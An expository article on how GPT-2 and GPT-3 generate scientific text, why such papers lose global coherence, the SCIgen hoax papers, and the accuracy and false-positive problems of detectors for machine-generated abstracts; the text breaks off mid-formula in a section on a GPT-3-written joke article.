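# Scientific papers generated by language models, and the limits of their coherence

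## How a language model writes technical text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Given the title of a scientific paper, it can produce an abstract, and given the abstract, it can produce an introduction. In 2019 and 2020 the American company OpenAI presented the models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose output was fluent enough for people to seriously try writing papers this way. Much of the resulting text from 2020 to 2022 had sentences that read like science and used the right terms for the field, but it did not hold together as a whole. For example, a number changed between the methods and the results, or the conclusion contradicted the data.

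Machine-generated papers date back at least to SCIgen, a 2005 program that filled in templates and had no model of language. GPT-2 and GPT-3 work differently, and how they produce sentences helps explain why a paper made of good sentences can still be bad.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses byte pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens and builds rare ones from smaller pieces. A word like "patients" will usually take one token, while the name of an obscure enzyme will take several. The model can therefore write any string of characters, including gene symbols that never occurred in its training text.

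At each step the model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the step with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after "Patients received", the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "a", then 0.1 to "daily", then 0.5 to "dose". The continuation "a daily dose" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02. Training adjusts the model to make the probability of real text as high as possible. This training objective has no separate term for whether a claim is true or whether it agrees with a claim made two pages earlier. Such agreement counts only to the extent that it helps predict the next token.

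Predicting words from earlier words is an old idea. A Markov chain does it by counting, usually from only the last word or two. Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, give an example from Tony Blair's speeches. "Majority of" occurs 246 times and "majority of people" 69 times, so the probability that "people" comes next is 69/246, or 0.28. Longer strings of words are too rare for counting to work well, and the resulting text is gibberish that a reader spots at once. GPT-2 computes its probabilities with a neural network, from as many as 1,024 preceding tokens.

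### Choosing the next token

The program still needs a rule for picking a token from the list of probabilities, and for GPT-2 the choice of rule mattered a great deal. The obvious rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested it on a large version of GPT-2, generating passages of up to 200 tokens. About 74% of the passages ended in a loop, defined as a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% for human text. Each repetition made the next one more probable, which kept the model in the loop.

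Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, stopped the loops but could make a passage incoherent. Tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are each very unlikely at a given point, but together they are drawn often enough to cause this. One sample, meant to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, switched to cattle in Bolivia that "say, 'Lunch, marge.'"

Most programs steer between these extremes. The simplest setting is temperature. Before there are probabilities the model has a raw score $x_i$ for each token, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores:

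$$p_i=\frac{\exp(x_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across the possible next words, so the highest-scoring ones are chosen less often. The table below shows this for an invented example where the text so far is "The trial enrolled 120" and the vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | patients | participants | mice |
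|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, repetition penalty of 1.2 on "patients" | 58.7% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. It drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Depending on the context, the set may hold a single token where only one word fits, or as many as a thousand where many could follow. At a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 fell into repetitive loops in 0.36% of passages, close to the rate in human text. The method improved the content less. When asked to continue a sentence about whales stranded in Western Australia, the model drifted into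 writing about birds. Holtzman and colleagues cautioned that statistics such as the repetition rate cannot properly measure coherence.

The last row of the table shows a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. It comes from *CTRL* (2019), a paper on another language model, which explains the need for it with a factual question. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer. Greedy decoding would avoid that but cause loops. *CTRL* therefore proposes decoding almost greedily and dividing the scores of used tokens by about 1.2. This penalizes only tokens with positive scores, because dividing a negative score by 1.2 raises it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected form that multiplies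 negative scores instead. It also describes the simpler penalties in OpenAI's programming interface, which subtract a fixed amount if a token has already been used and a further amount for each occurrence.

The repetition penalty has a drawback in technical prose, because a paper has to keep using the same terms. In the invented example, the penalty lowers the combined probability of "patients" and "participants" to 88.9%, just below the nucleus threshold of 0.9, so "mice" becomes a candidate again. Real vocabularies are far larger, but the penalty still makes a new word more likely where the old one was correct. The problem has mostly gone away for the strongest recent chat models, which, according to *LZ Penalty* (2025), largely do without a repetition penalty even under greedy decoding.

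### The context window, prompts and fine-tuning

All this depends on the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens, and GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had one of 2,048. The window has to hold both the prompt, which is the text a person supplies for the model to continue or answer, and everything the model has added.

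A token of English averages roughly three quarters of a word, so the two windows come to about 770 and 1,500 words. An abstract of 150 to 300 words fits into either with plenty of room. A full paper does not. At 5,000 words it needs some 6,700 tokens, more than six times GPT-2's window and more than three times GPT-3's. A program can carry on past the limit by sliding the window forward, as the makers of *CTRL* did with their model, but the oldest tokens then drop out. Once the methods section has gone, the sample size it gave has no influence on the results section, unless some later sentence happened to repeat it. (Current models have windows that hold many papers at once.)

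Fine-tuning and prompting are the two ways to get a general model to write scientific text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on one kind of text, such as biomedical abstracts. This changes its weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute probabilities. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and instead puts text in the model's context window. The prompt may be only a title, or it may include worked examples, and GPT-3's window could usually fit 10 to 100 of them.

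Examples in a prompt can make a large difference. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model needs the whole passage to guess its last word, GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples and 86.4% with them. But a prompt uses up space in the context window and has no effect once it slides out, whereas fine-tuning lasts. A model fine-tuned on abstracts will reliably produce text with the vocabulary and order of an abstract, but the numbers in it may not agree with each other.

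### Local and global coherence

A text has local coherence if each sentence is well formed and follows naturally from the one or two before it. It has global coherence if its claims, methods, numbers and conclusions agree with and support one another throughout. The following abstract is invented, and has the first property without the second:

> We randomly assigned 84 adults with chronic insomnia to melatonin or placebo for six weeks. Sleep diaries showed no difference between the groups in total sleep time. The 212 respondents to the survey also rated their daytime alertness, which rose with the dose they reported taking. Melatonin therefore lengthens sleep in adults with insomnia, and clinicians should consider it as a first treatment.

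Any of these sentences could appear in a published abstract, and a reader who skims will probably not notice a problem. But the sample size changes from 84 people to 212, and the method changes too. The first sentence describes a trial in which the researchers decide who takes what, while the third describes a survey of people who chose their own dose. The conclusion is also wrong, because the second sentence reports that melatonin made no difference to how long people slept. It seems to follow because the sentence just before it reports a good result for alertness, which is a different outcome.

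The number 212 follows "The" at the start of the third sentence, where the nearby words would allow many numbers. Only the "84" some two dozen words earlier rules most of them out. *Coherence boosting* (2021) measured this kind of dependence by counting a token as long-dependent if the model gives it a probability of at least 20% with the full context but less than 5% with only the previous 20 tokens. A correctly repeated "84" could well be such a token. The paper used this count, with other measures, to compare human text with the output of GPT-2 Large, and found that giving distant context more influence during generation brought the model's text closer to the human figures. The passages were at most 200 tokens long, so "long-range" here means the length of a paragraph or two. A token can also depend on distant text without agreeing with it.

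In their paper's limitations section, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that GPT-3's samples sometimes repeat the same ideas across a document, "start to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages", contradict themselves, and occasionally contain sentences or paragraphs that do not follow from what came before. They did not report how often these problems occurred. They also found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. The two findings are compatible because a short article has less room for contradictions.

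That section acknowledges two further limitations that matter for scientific writing. GPT-3 did little better than chance on a test of whether one sentence implies another, and a writer has to make a similar judgment to keep a conclusion consistent with the results. The training objective also weights every token equally, regardless of importance, so getting "84" right in the invented abstract would count as much as getting "the" right. At the time, there was disagreement about how far such properties explained the failure of longer texts.

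The statement describes a 2020 model. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested more than 30 newer models on questions about long documents and tracked how often an answer reached the length limit, which is usually a sign of an endless loop. This happened rarely with the largest models and more often with small ones. That is encouraging, but a loop is the crudest form of incoherence, and counting loops would miss an error such as a sample size that changes halfway through a paper.

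### SCIgen and the template papers

SCIgen is the natural baseline for the coherence of generated papers, because it produced whole papers whose content was incoherent. Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn wrote it in a week or two as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because they were annoyed by conferences that spammed researchers with invitations and charged them fees. They stated on the program's web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, that their aim was to "maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

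The program uses a hand-written context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with text. Nate Eldredge, who adapted the code to produce mathematics papers, explains on That's Mathematics that it starts with a basic template and fills in the blanks, sometimes with text that contains more blanks. Labbé and colleagues give a toy example based on Churchill's wartime speech. Its basic clause is "We shall V in the W", where V is any of six verbs and W any of six places, which produces clauses such as "we shall dig in the oceans". After each clause, the speech ends with a probability of 1/4 and otherwise continues with another clause, so speeches average four clauses.

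SCIgen fills handwritten templates with jargon. One of its opening templates begins "Many SCI_PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for SCI_GENERIC_NOUN", and its best-known paper begins "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control". The grammar also supplies the section headings, graphs and references. The sentences are grammatical because people wrote the templates, but a context-free grammar fills each blank independently, so nothing carries over from one sentence to the next except the general subject of computer science. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were a real advance because each token they generate depends on the preceding text in the context window.

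"Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", a paper about congestion control, made SCIgen famous. Three MIT students sent two papers to a 2005 conference, the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, which accepted "Rooter" and rejected the other. According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, the conference accepted "Rooter" as a non-reviewed paper and withdrew the students' invitation after they revealed the hoax.

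Other people then used the program to pad their publication lists. The French computer scientist Cyril Labbé found generated papers in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Springer had published 16 of them and the engineering association IEEE over 100, and both publishers removed them. A later systematic search, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and deleted 34 without notice, but the other 197 were still available, some for sale.

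These acceptances don't show that the papers made sense to anyone. "Rooter" was accepted without review. The later papers were supposedly peer reviewed, but passing a review that accepts meaningless text is no evidence that a paper has meaning. Axios' *Publisher retracts computer-generated research papers*, which covers five more cases at IOP Publishing, likewise concluded that such papers are better evidence of some publishers' standards than of how well computers write. The texts were also not especially good imitations. Labbé and colleagues counted about 1,540 different words per 10,000 in SCIgen's output, compared with about 2,180 in real computer science papers, and software could identify the fakes quite easily.

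Human readers had a harder time, and Stan Kelly-Bootle explained why in ACM Queue in July 2005, within months of the hoax. The sentences of such a paper may be "individually impeccable, although nonsense in toto", and a reader from a neighbouring field may blame his own ignorance for the confusion. Kelly-Bootle thought a reliable filter would need several experts to read the whole paper. Language models made the problem worse because their sentences also connect to one another.

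Another kind of machine-made nonsense can look similar but has a different origin. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected odd substitutes for established terms in published articles, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. They suspected that translation, rewriting or text-generation software had produced them. In a later article, Cabanac, Labbé and Joelving attributed most such phrases to paraphrasing tools, which people use to hide copied text from plagiarism checks. If so, the fault is nearly the reverse of GPT-3's. The individual words are wrong, but the argument may be sound because a competent author wrote the original.

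## GPT-2 and the fake abstract

Abstracts suited GPT-2 because they fit whole in its context window and there were plenty to train on. In June 2020 a developer who goes by chrisliu (2020) released a version of GPT-2 that writes an abstract from a title. It was trained on nearly 100,000 titles and abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them. The papers covered artificial intelligence, machine learning, language and computer vision.

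chrisliu fine-tuned GPT-2 with an existing method, turning each paper into one string of text: a start marker, the title, a separator, the abstract and an end marker. GPT-2 trained on 90,000 of these strings, passing through the full set five times. When a person types a new title and the separator, the model will probably continue with an abstract on that subject. Generation stops at the end marker.

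On papers outside its training data the model had a perplexity of 14.9. Perplexity comes from the probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=p(s_1,\dots,s_n)^{-1/n}$$

A value of 14.9 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain at each step as if 15 tokens were equally likely. The value measures how well the model predicted abstracts that people had written, not whether the abstracts it generated made sense.

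A title and its abstract average only about 230 tokens in this collection, so a contradiction can't be due to earlier text falling outside the context window. A more basic difficulty is that a title gives little beyond the subject of a study, so the model has to invent the sample size and findings and keep them consistent throughout the abstract.

Dividing a paper between models makes coherence even harder to maintain. Mosca, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, fine-tuned three copies of the smallest GPT-2 to write an abstract, an introduction and a conclusion, each from the title alone. They observed inconsistencies between the sections, as might be expected when each model worked without the text of the other two.

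### An abstract about prostate cancer

In *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022) studied how well software could detect such abstracts. They fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters (weights), on scientific abstracts and printed some of the output in an appendix. One sample, about 165 words long, describes a laboratory test for telling prostate cancer cells from normal tissue.

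Much of the abstract looks right. It moves from the purpose of the study to the measurements, the results and an interpretation. It introduces "PCa" as the abbreviation for prostate cancer and uses it consistently. It mentions real laboratory techniques and refers to chromosomal aberrations in the methods, the results and the interpretation.

The problems appear when a reader looks for the study's findings. One sentence reads "We did not detect chromosomal aberrations" in the patients, but two sentences later the abstract gives a cause for "excessive chromosomal aberrations". The second sentence lists five substances that the researchers measured, but the abstract reports no results for them. The final sentence names five other substances instead. The abstract makes no comparison with normal tissue, although that was the purpose of the laboratory test. The cells that went through genetic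 screening came from only three patients.

The abstract ends with a notice that it has been truncated at 250 words. Medical databases used to add this notice to long abstracts, and GPT-2 reproduced it after only 165 words. Local coherence isn't perfect either. The word "chromosomal" appears twice in a row, and the phrase "one viable Gdp from each patient" has no clear meaning.

Rodriguez and colleagues also went through 75 generated biomedical abstracts and listed errors they noticed. Several are errors in arithmetic or counting. One abstract reports 66 blocked vessels and then describes 31 of them as 90%, when 31 out of 66 is 47%. Another describes six groups of 75 children, but gives the first group 66 members and the second 166. A third refers to three rules but lists only two. The errors also include invented words such as "halliopeusing" and the abbreviation LMCMA for "left middle cerebral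 artery". The list doesn't give the share of abstracts with each kind of error, so it doesn't show how common contradictions were.

### Training a detector

Some detectors score a text by how probable its words are according to a language model. Others learn from labelled examples. Rodriguez and colleagues built one of this second type from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Programmers can turn RoBERTa into a detector by replacing its output with a score for "generated" and fine-tuning it on human-written and generated texts. OpenAI had also used RoBERTa to build a detector for GPT-2, and reported an accuracy of about 95% on text from the largest GPT-2. Cabanac and colleagues found that OpenAI's detector also gave high "fake" scores to automatic translations.

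In practice a publisher would not have the model that a forger used. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore trained the forger's GPT-2 on one collection of abstracts, mostly biomedical, and fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for the defender on a different collection. The defender first trained the detector on this second model's output mixed with real abstracts, then on a small number of labelled examples from the forger's side. The test used 1,000 real abstracts and 1,000 generated by the forger's model, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

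The table shows the accuracy of the large version of RoBERTa when the first round used biomedical text.

| Abstracts in the first round | No labelled examples | 100 labelled examples | 10,000 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Without labelled examples, the detector's accuracy never exceeded 0.67. This is a poor result given that both generators were GPT-2 models of the same size and differed only in their training abstracts and temperature. A hundred labelled examples raised the accuracy to 0.89, provided that the first round of training was neither too small nor too large. With more first-round text, the detector probably fitted the wrong generator too closely. The effect was stronger when the first round used physics abstracts. In that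 case, with 100 labelled examples, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.62 as the first round grew from 1,000 abstracts to 10,000.

The labelled examples stand for the work of a subject expert who reads abstracts and picks out the fakes. No expert did this. The researchers already knew which abstracts GPT-2 had written, and they assumed that an expert could label them correctly, while acknowledging that real experts might make mistakes. The 0.89 therefore depends on an untested human skill. (Others later put abstracts by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, before human reviewers.)

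### Precision and recall

Accuracy does not distinguish between missing a fake and accusing a human author. Two other measures do. Recall is the share of generated texts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are generated:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of generated texts flagged, $FN$ the number of generated texts missed, and $FP$ the number of human texts wrongly flagged.

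One detector in the table, with 10,000 abstracts in the first round and 100 labelled examples, had an accuracy of 0.81 and a recall of 0.95. It therefore flagged 950 of the 1,000 generated abstracts. It classified about 1,620 of the 2,000 abstracts correctly, including 670 human ones. The other 330 human abstracts were false positives, so its precision was 950/1,280, or 0.74.

Precision also depends on how common fakes are. If only 100 of 10,000 abstracts were generated, the same detector would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 3,270 human abstracts. Fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. A test set that is half fake greatly overstates how useful a detector would be to a journal with few fake submissions.

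### From paragraphs to whole papers

Rodriguez and colleagues then moved on to full biomedical papers. They took 500 human-written papers and altered another 500 by replacing paragraphs with text from GPT-2. They ran five versions of the test, which ranged from replacing one paragraph in each paper to replacing all of them. For each new paragraph, they prompted GPT-2 with at most the last 256 tokens of the paragraph before it.

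One altered paper is a study of dietary salt. A human-written paragraph describes how a school cafeteria prepared low-sodium meals, and the generated paragraph after it describes the control diet, in which yogurt counts as a fruit. The generated text stays on topic, but GPT-2 had no access to the rest of the paper, so the details of the diet could match other sections only by luck.

The detector scored each paragraph separately. If $s_i$ is the estimated probability that paragraph $i$ is generated, then the probability that the paper contains at least one generated paragraph is

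$$P=1-\prod_i(1-s_i)$$

This formula treats the paragraphs as independent. If they are, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human paragraphs has an 87% chance ($1 - 0.95^{40}$) of raising at least one false alarm in a human paper of 40 paragraphs. To reduce that chance to 5%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.13% of human paragraphs.

The actual results were close to the calculated ones. The detector found at least 99% of the altered papers, but its precision was only 0.55 to 0.56. With equal numbers of human and altered papers, that means it flagged roughly 80% of the human ones.

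Errors are not fully independent, since an unusual writing style may set off several false alarms in the same paper. This overlap slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found a similar effect with many detectors on one text instead of one detector on many paragraphs. They ran 23 detectors, each set to a false-positive rate of 1%, on human abstracts. If the errors had been independent, 21% of the abstracts would have set off at least one false alarm, but 11.9% did.

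Most of the false alarms in the GPT-2 study came from short paragraphs, so Rodriguez and colleagues tried ignoring every paragraph below a certain length. With a threshold of 1,000 characters, or about 150 words, they got these results:

| Paragraphs replaced by GPT-2 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| About 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| About half | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
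| About 10% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Exactly one | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The detector was very good at finding wholly generated papers but poor at finding papers with only one generated paragraph. The length threshold explains most of the difference, because it removed that paragraph from 64% of the latter. Recall on these papers was 37%, close to the 36% that still contained generated text. Lowering the threshold to 500 characters raised recall to 78% but cut precision to 74%.

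Short texts remain a problem for newer detectors. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *MELD* that their detector has a false-positive rate of 1.6% overall and 5.5% for texts of at most 192 words.

None of these figures measures global coherence. The detector scored each paragraph separately, so a paper with a clinical trial in its methods and a survey in its results could pass if each paragraph read like human writing. The detector could also flag a consistent paper because of its wording. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that continuing from the previous paragraph would probably help generated text get past detectors that check coherence, and they left such detectors to future work. Measures that compare the parts of a paper are a separate line of research.

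### The DAGPap22 competition

A competition in the same year seemed at first to show that detection was easy. The publisher Elsevier organized DAGPap22 with Cyril Labbé, who had earlier tracked down the SCIgen papers. Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues (2022) report in *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* that entrants received 5,327 short excerpts for training and had to classify another 21,310 as human or fake. About 69% were labeled fake, a category that covered text from GPT-3 and a smaller model, automatic summaries, machine paraphrases, and excerpts from retracted papers, some of which people may have written.

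Fourteen teams took part, and the best had an F1 score above 99%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number that is high only when both are high:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Part of the explanation is that some fakes had obvious giveaways. Most of the automatic summaries opened with stock phrases such as "This paper is focused on". Even a simple program that only weighed word frequency recognized nearly all the summaries and 95.5% of the GPT-3 excerpts. But it correctly identified only 57% of the original human abstracts, so it would have labeled many honest authors' work as fake.

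The winner, Rosati (2022), then showed in *SynSciPass* that a high score in the competition did not carry over to other text. A detector that had scored 99.6 on the competition data was tested on a new collection of scientific passages, and its F1 fell to 31.4. On a mixture of human English passages and Google translations from Spanish, its F1 was 52.0, no better than guessing. Flagging translations would be harmful even if the detector did it reliably, because a researcher who writes in Spanish and has the text translated has done nothing wrong. Rosati also removed the output of one language model, BLOOM, from a detector's training data, and the detector's F1 on BLOOM's text dropped from 96.3 to 28.0.

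Mosca and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors of whole papers. Their best detector was 99.96% accurate on text from the generators it was trained on, but it identified only 25.9% of papers by GPT-3, which was not used in its training. The organizers of DAGPap22 concluded that publishers could not yet rely on detectors in their everyday work.

High scores of this kind can also come from vocabulary alone. For *Detection of Fake Generated Scientific Abstracts* (2023), Theocharopoulos, Anagnostou and colleagues had GPT-3 write abstracts for 14,331 real titles of coronavirus papers. Before training their classifiers, they deleted common words such as "the" and all numbers from both the real and the generated abstracts, so the classifiers couldn't detect a changed sample size. The best classifiers were still 98.7% accurate, and one that ignored word order reached 98.0%.

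Rosati objected to using coherence as a sign of machine authorship. People also write poor papers, and models would improve, so it is better to treat a text's quality and its origin as separate questions. That seems right, so detection rates, whether high or low, are weak evidence about coherence.

### The Liyanage corpus

*A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (Liyanage, Buscaldi and Nazarenko, 2022) presents a much smaller collection, but half of it comes closer to testing coherence. That half contains 100 human-written abstracts in which a language model replaced one or more sentences. The model was ArXiv-NLP, a small GPT-2 that the company Hugging Face had fine-tuned on papers about language processing. It wrote the sentence that states the paper's proposal and the text after phrases such as "Our results show that", so the new sentences had to fit an existing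 argument.

The generated sentences often fit the surrounding abstract only loosely. One abstract is about robots whose bodies and controllers evolve together and can end up mismatched. It says that a learning period for newborn robots might help, but that nobody has tested this properly. The original paper then tests it. In the altered version, the next sentence stays on the same general subject but proposes a learning framework that combines a robot and a human model, and the idea remains untested.

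The other half of the corpus consists of 100 papers generated by GPT-2, averaging 1,243 words. Liyanage and colleagues left out the methods and results sections because they contain many tables and diagrams, but these are also the sections where consistent numbers matter most. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each original paper separately and gave it the paper's first 50 words as a prompt, so much of the output is close to a copy.

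The best detector was 62.5% accurate on the generated papers and 70.2% on the altered abstracts. These figures are weak evidence that GPT-2's text was hard to spot, because they rest on a few dozen test texts, and the corpus is more useful for its examples than for its scores. Some of the simpler classifiers scored around 20%, far worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the training data sometimes contained the original of a paper whose near-copy was in the test, so the classifier labeled the copy "human".

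### Detectors in 2026

Detectors have improved greatly since then, but they can still fail on a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 model versions to rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The versions were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one, with two sharp exceptions. In the worst case, the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8% with a single release from Meta. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector missed more than two thirds of each version's rewrites.

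The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts and missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. In 2026 a leading computer science conference used such a detector to reject 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the submissions to one part of its programme.

Machine-written text in papers is also different now. Li and colleagues ran their detector on sections of arXiv papers from January to July 2026, and it flagged 25.4% of the sections. It classified most of these as polished or paraphrased and fewer than 2% as written from scratch. When a model polishes or paraphrases text, a person has usually supplied the findings, whereas GPT-2 had to invent them from a title.

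In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran an experiment similar to the paragraph experiment with 15 modern models. They removed a proof or a paragraph from a human paper and had a model write the missing passage. The model had the rest of the paper in its prompt, whereas GPT-2 had been given 256 tokens. Their detector caught 92% of the proofs and 93% of the other passages written by the strongest models, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They considered and rejected the explanation that the generated mathematics stood out because it contained more errors.

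## A full article assembled from GPT-3 output

In March 2022 Ayache and Omand published *Generating Scientific Articles with Machine Learning*, a complete research article with an abstract, a results table, a discussion and references. GPT-3 wrote everything except a disclaimer, which people wrote. The article is openly a joke. It resembles the joke papers astronomers traditionally post for 1 April, though it doesn't call itself an April Fools' paper. Astrobites' *The April Fools Paper Review Process* (2023) gives mock peer reviews of 18 such papers from that year.

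The largest GPT-3 model that Brown and colleagues trained has 175 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as the GPT-2 model that generated the prostate cancer abstract. A reader of a whole article can also follow a single claim from the abstract to the discussion.

### Starting with the abstract

Ayache and Omand first had GPT-3 write an abstract. They then got a title and a structure for the article before querying the model separately for each section. They picked the outputs by hand, so the article is not a random sample of GPT-3's writing.

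Researchers usually write an abstract once they have something to summarize, but here the abstract came first and there was no study. Ayache and Omand had only queried a finished model, so GPT-3 had to invent the method and the results. The abstract reports a method that learns from "a data set of scientific papers" and an evaluation against articles written by people.

The abstract avoids this problem by being vague. It first describes a way of generating articles from a collection of papers, then states that an algorithm learns "the structure of a scientific article" from them, and then that the algorithm uses them to generate an article. These sentences connect well, but together they add almost nothing to the title. The abstract doesn't name the algorithm or give the size of the collection. It contains no numbers, so a later section could hardly contradict it on a detail. One of the few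 definite statements is that the generated article is "of similar quality to the manually written articles". The abstract mentions only one generated article, but the results table has ten.

### Six descriptions of one method

"A machine-learning algorithm" could be almost anything, and over the course of the article it becomes six different things:

| The method is | What that means |
|---|---|
| A variant of GPT-3 | A language model that predicts each token from all the tokens in its context window |
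| An LSTM (long short-term memory) network | An older type of neural network, which reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward |
| A mixture of networks | Several networks whose outputs the program combines |
| An actor-critic algorithm | A way of learning by trial and error, where one part chooses actions and another predicts the reward |
| A linear function | A weighted sum of the inputs, such as 2x + 3y |
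| A Wasserstein loss | A measure of how far generated examples are, as a group, from real ones |

Some of these could be parts of the same system. For example, a programmer could use a variant of GPT-3 as the actor, treat each token it writes as an action, and train a critic to predict how highly readers will rate the result. A paper on such a system would have to explain what each part does and where the ratings come from, but Ayache and Omand's article instead presents each item as the method.

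Several of them also can't fill that role. GPT-3 and an LSTM are alternative designs for the same job, so a network is one or the other. An actor-critic algorithm is a way to train a network. A linear function, which turns numbers into another number, is far too simple to write an article by itself. A loss only measures how badly a generator is doing. Someone who wanted to repeat the study would not know what program to write.

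The Wasserstein loss looks the most technical, and the article cites a real paper for it. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the underlying distance as the cost of moving one heap of probability until it has the shape of another. In symbols, the distance between the real distribution $P_r$ and the generated one $P_g$ is

$$W(P_r,P_g)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

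where $\gamma$ is a plan for how much probability to move from each point $x$ to each point $y$, and the formula takes the cheapest plan.

Their simplest example shows why this is useful. Suppose the real data lie along a vertical line and the generated data lie along a parallel line at a distance $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance equals $\theta$, so it shrinks as the lines approach each other. An older measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, stays at log 2, about 0.69, until the lines coincide, so it doesn't reflect any improvement in the generator before then.

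That advantage depends on data that can change by tiny amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel, and Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on small pictures of bedrooms. Text, however, is made of separate tokens. Arjovsky and colleagues note in an appendix that when the number of possible outputs is finite, the two kinds of measure agree on whether one distribution is approaching another. A methods section that used this loss for articles would therefore need to justify the choice. It would also need to describe a generator, a second network to estimate the distance, and a training procedure. The procedure matters because training sometimes became unstable with Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights, and Arjovsky and colleagues switched to another.

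The article also refers to a "Lemma 2.1", but the cited paper has no lemma with that number. Its numbered results are four theorems and a corollary.

Shared vocabulary may explain some of the drift from one method to the next. Arjovsky and colleagues call their second network a "critic" and observe that in one test it converges to a linear function, so "critic", "linear function" and "Wasserstein" occur close together in a real paper. But their critic compares real and generated examples, while the critic in an actor-critic algorithm predicts future reward. A model that had learned which words tend to appear together could easily switch between the two meanings. This is only a guess, since nobody can trace a given sentence in the article to its source.

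Another reference fails in a similar way. The article cites Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) for a previous method of generating scientific papers. *Dropout*, the paper cited, describes how to keep a large network from fitting its training data too closely by randomly switching off some of its units during training. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

### The results table

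The table gives precision, recall and F1 for the generated articles and for human-written ones. F1, which combines the other two, follows correctly from them in every row. This is more than a reader might expect from a program that predicts words, but it is weaker evidence of calculation than it seems. For a precision $P$ and a recall $R$, the formula for F1 can be rearranged as

$$F_1=\frac{P+R}{2}-\frac{(P-R)^2}{2(P+R)}$$

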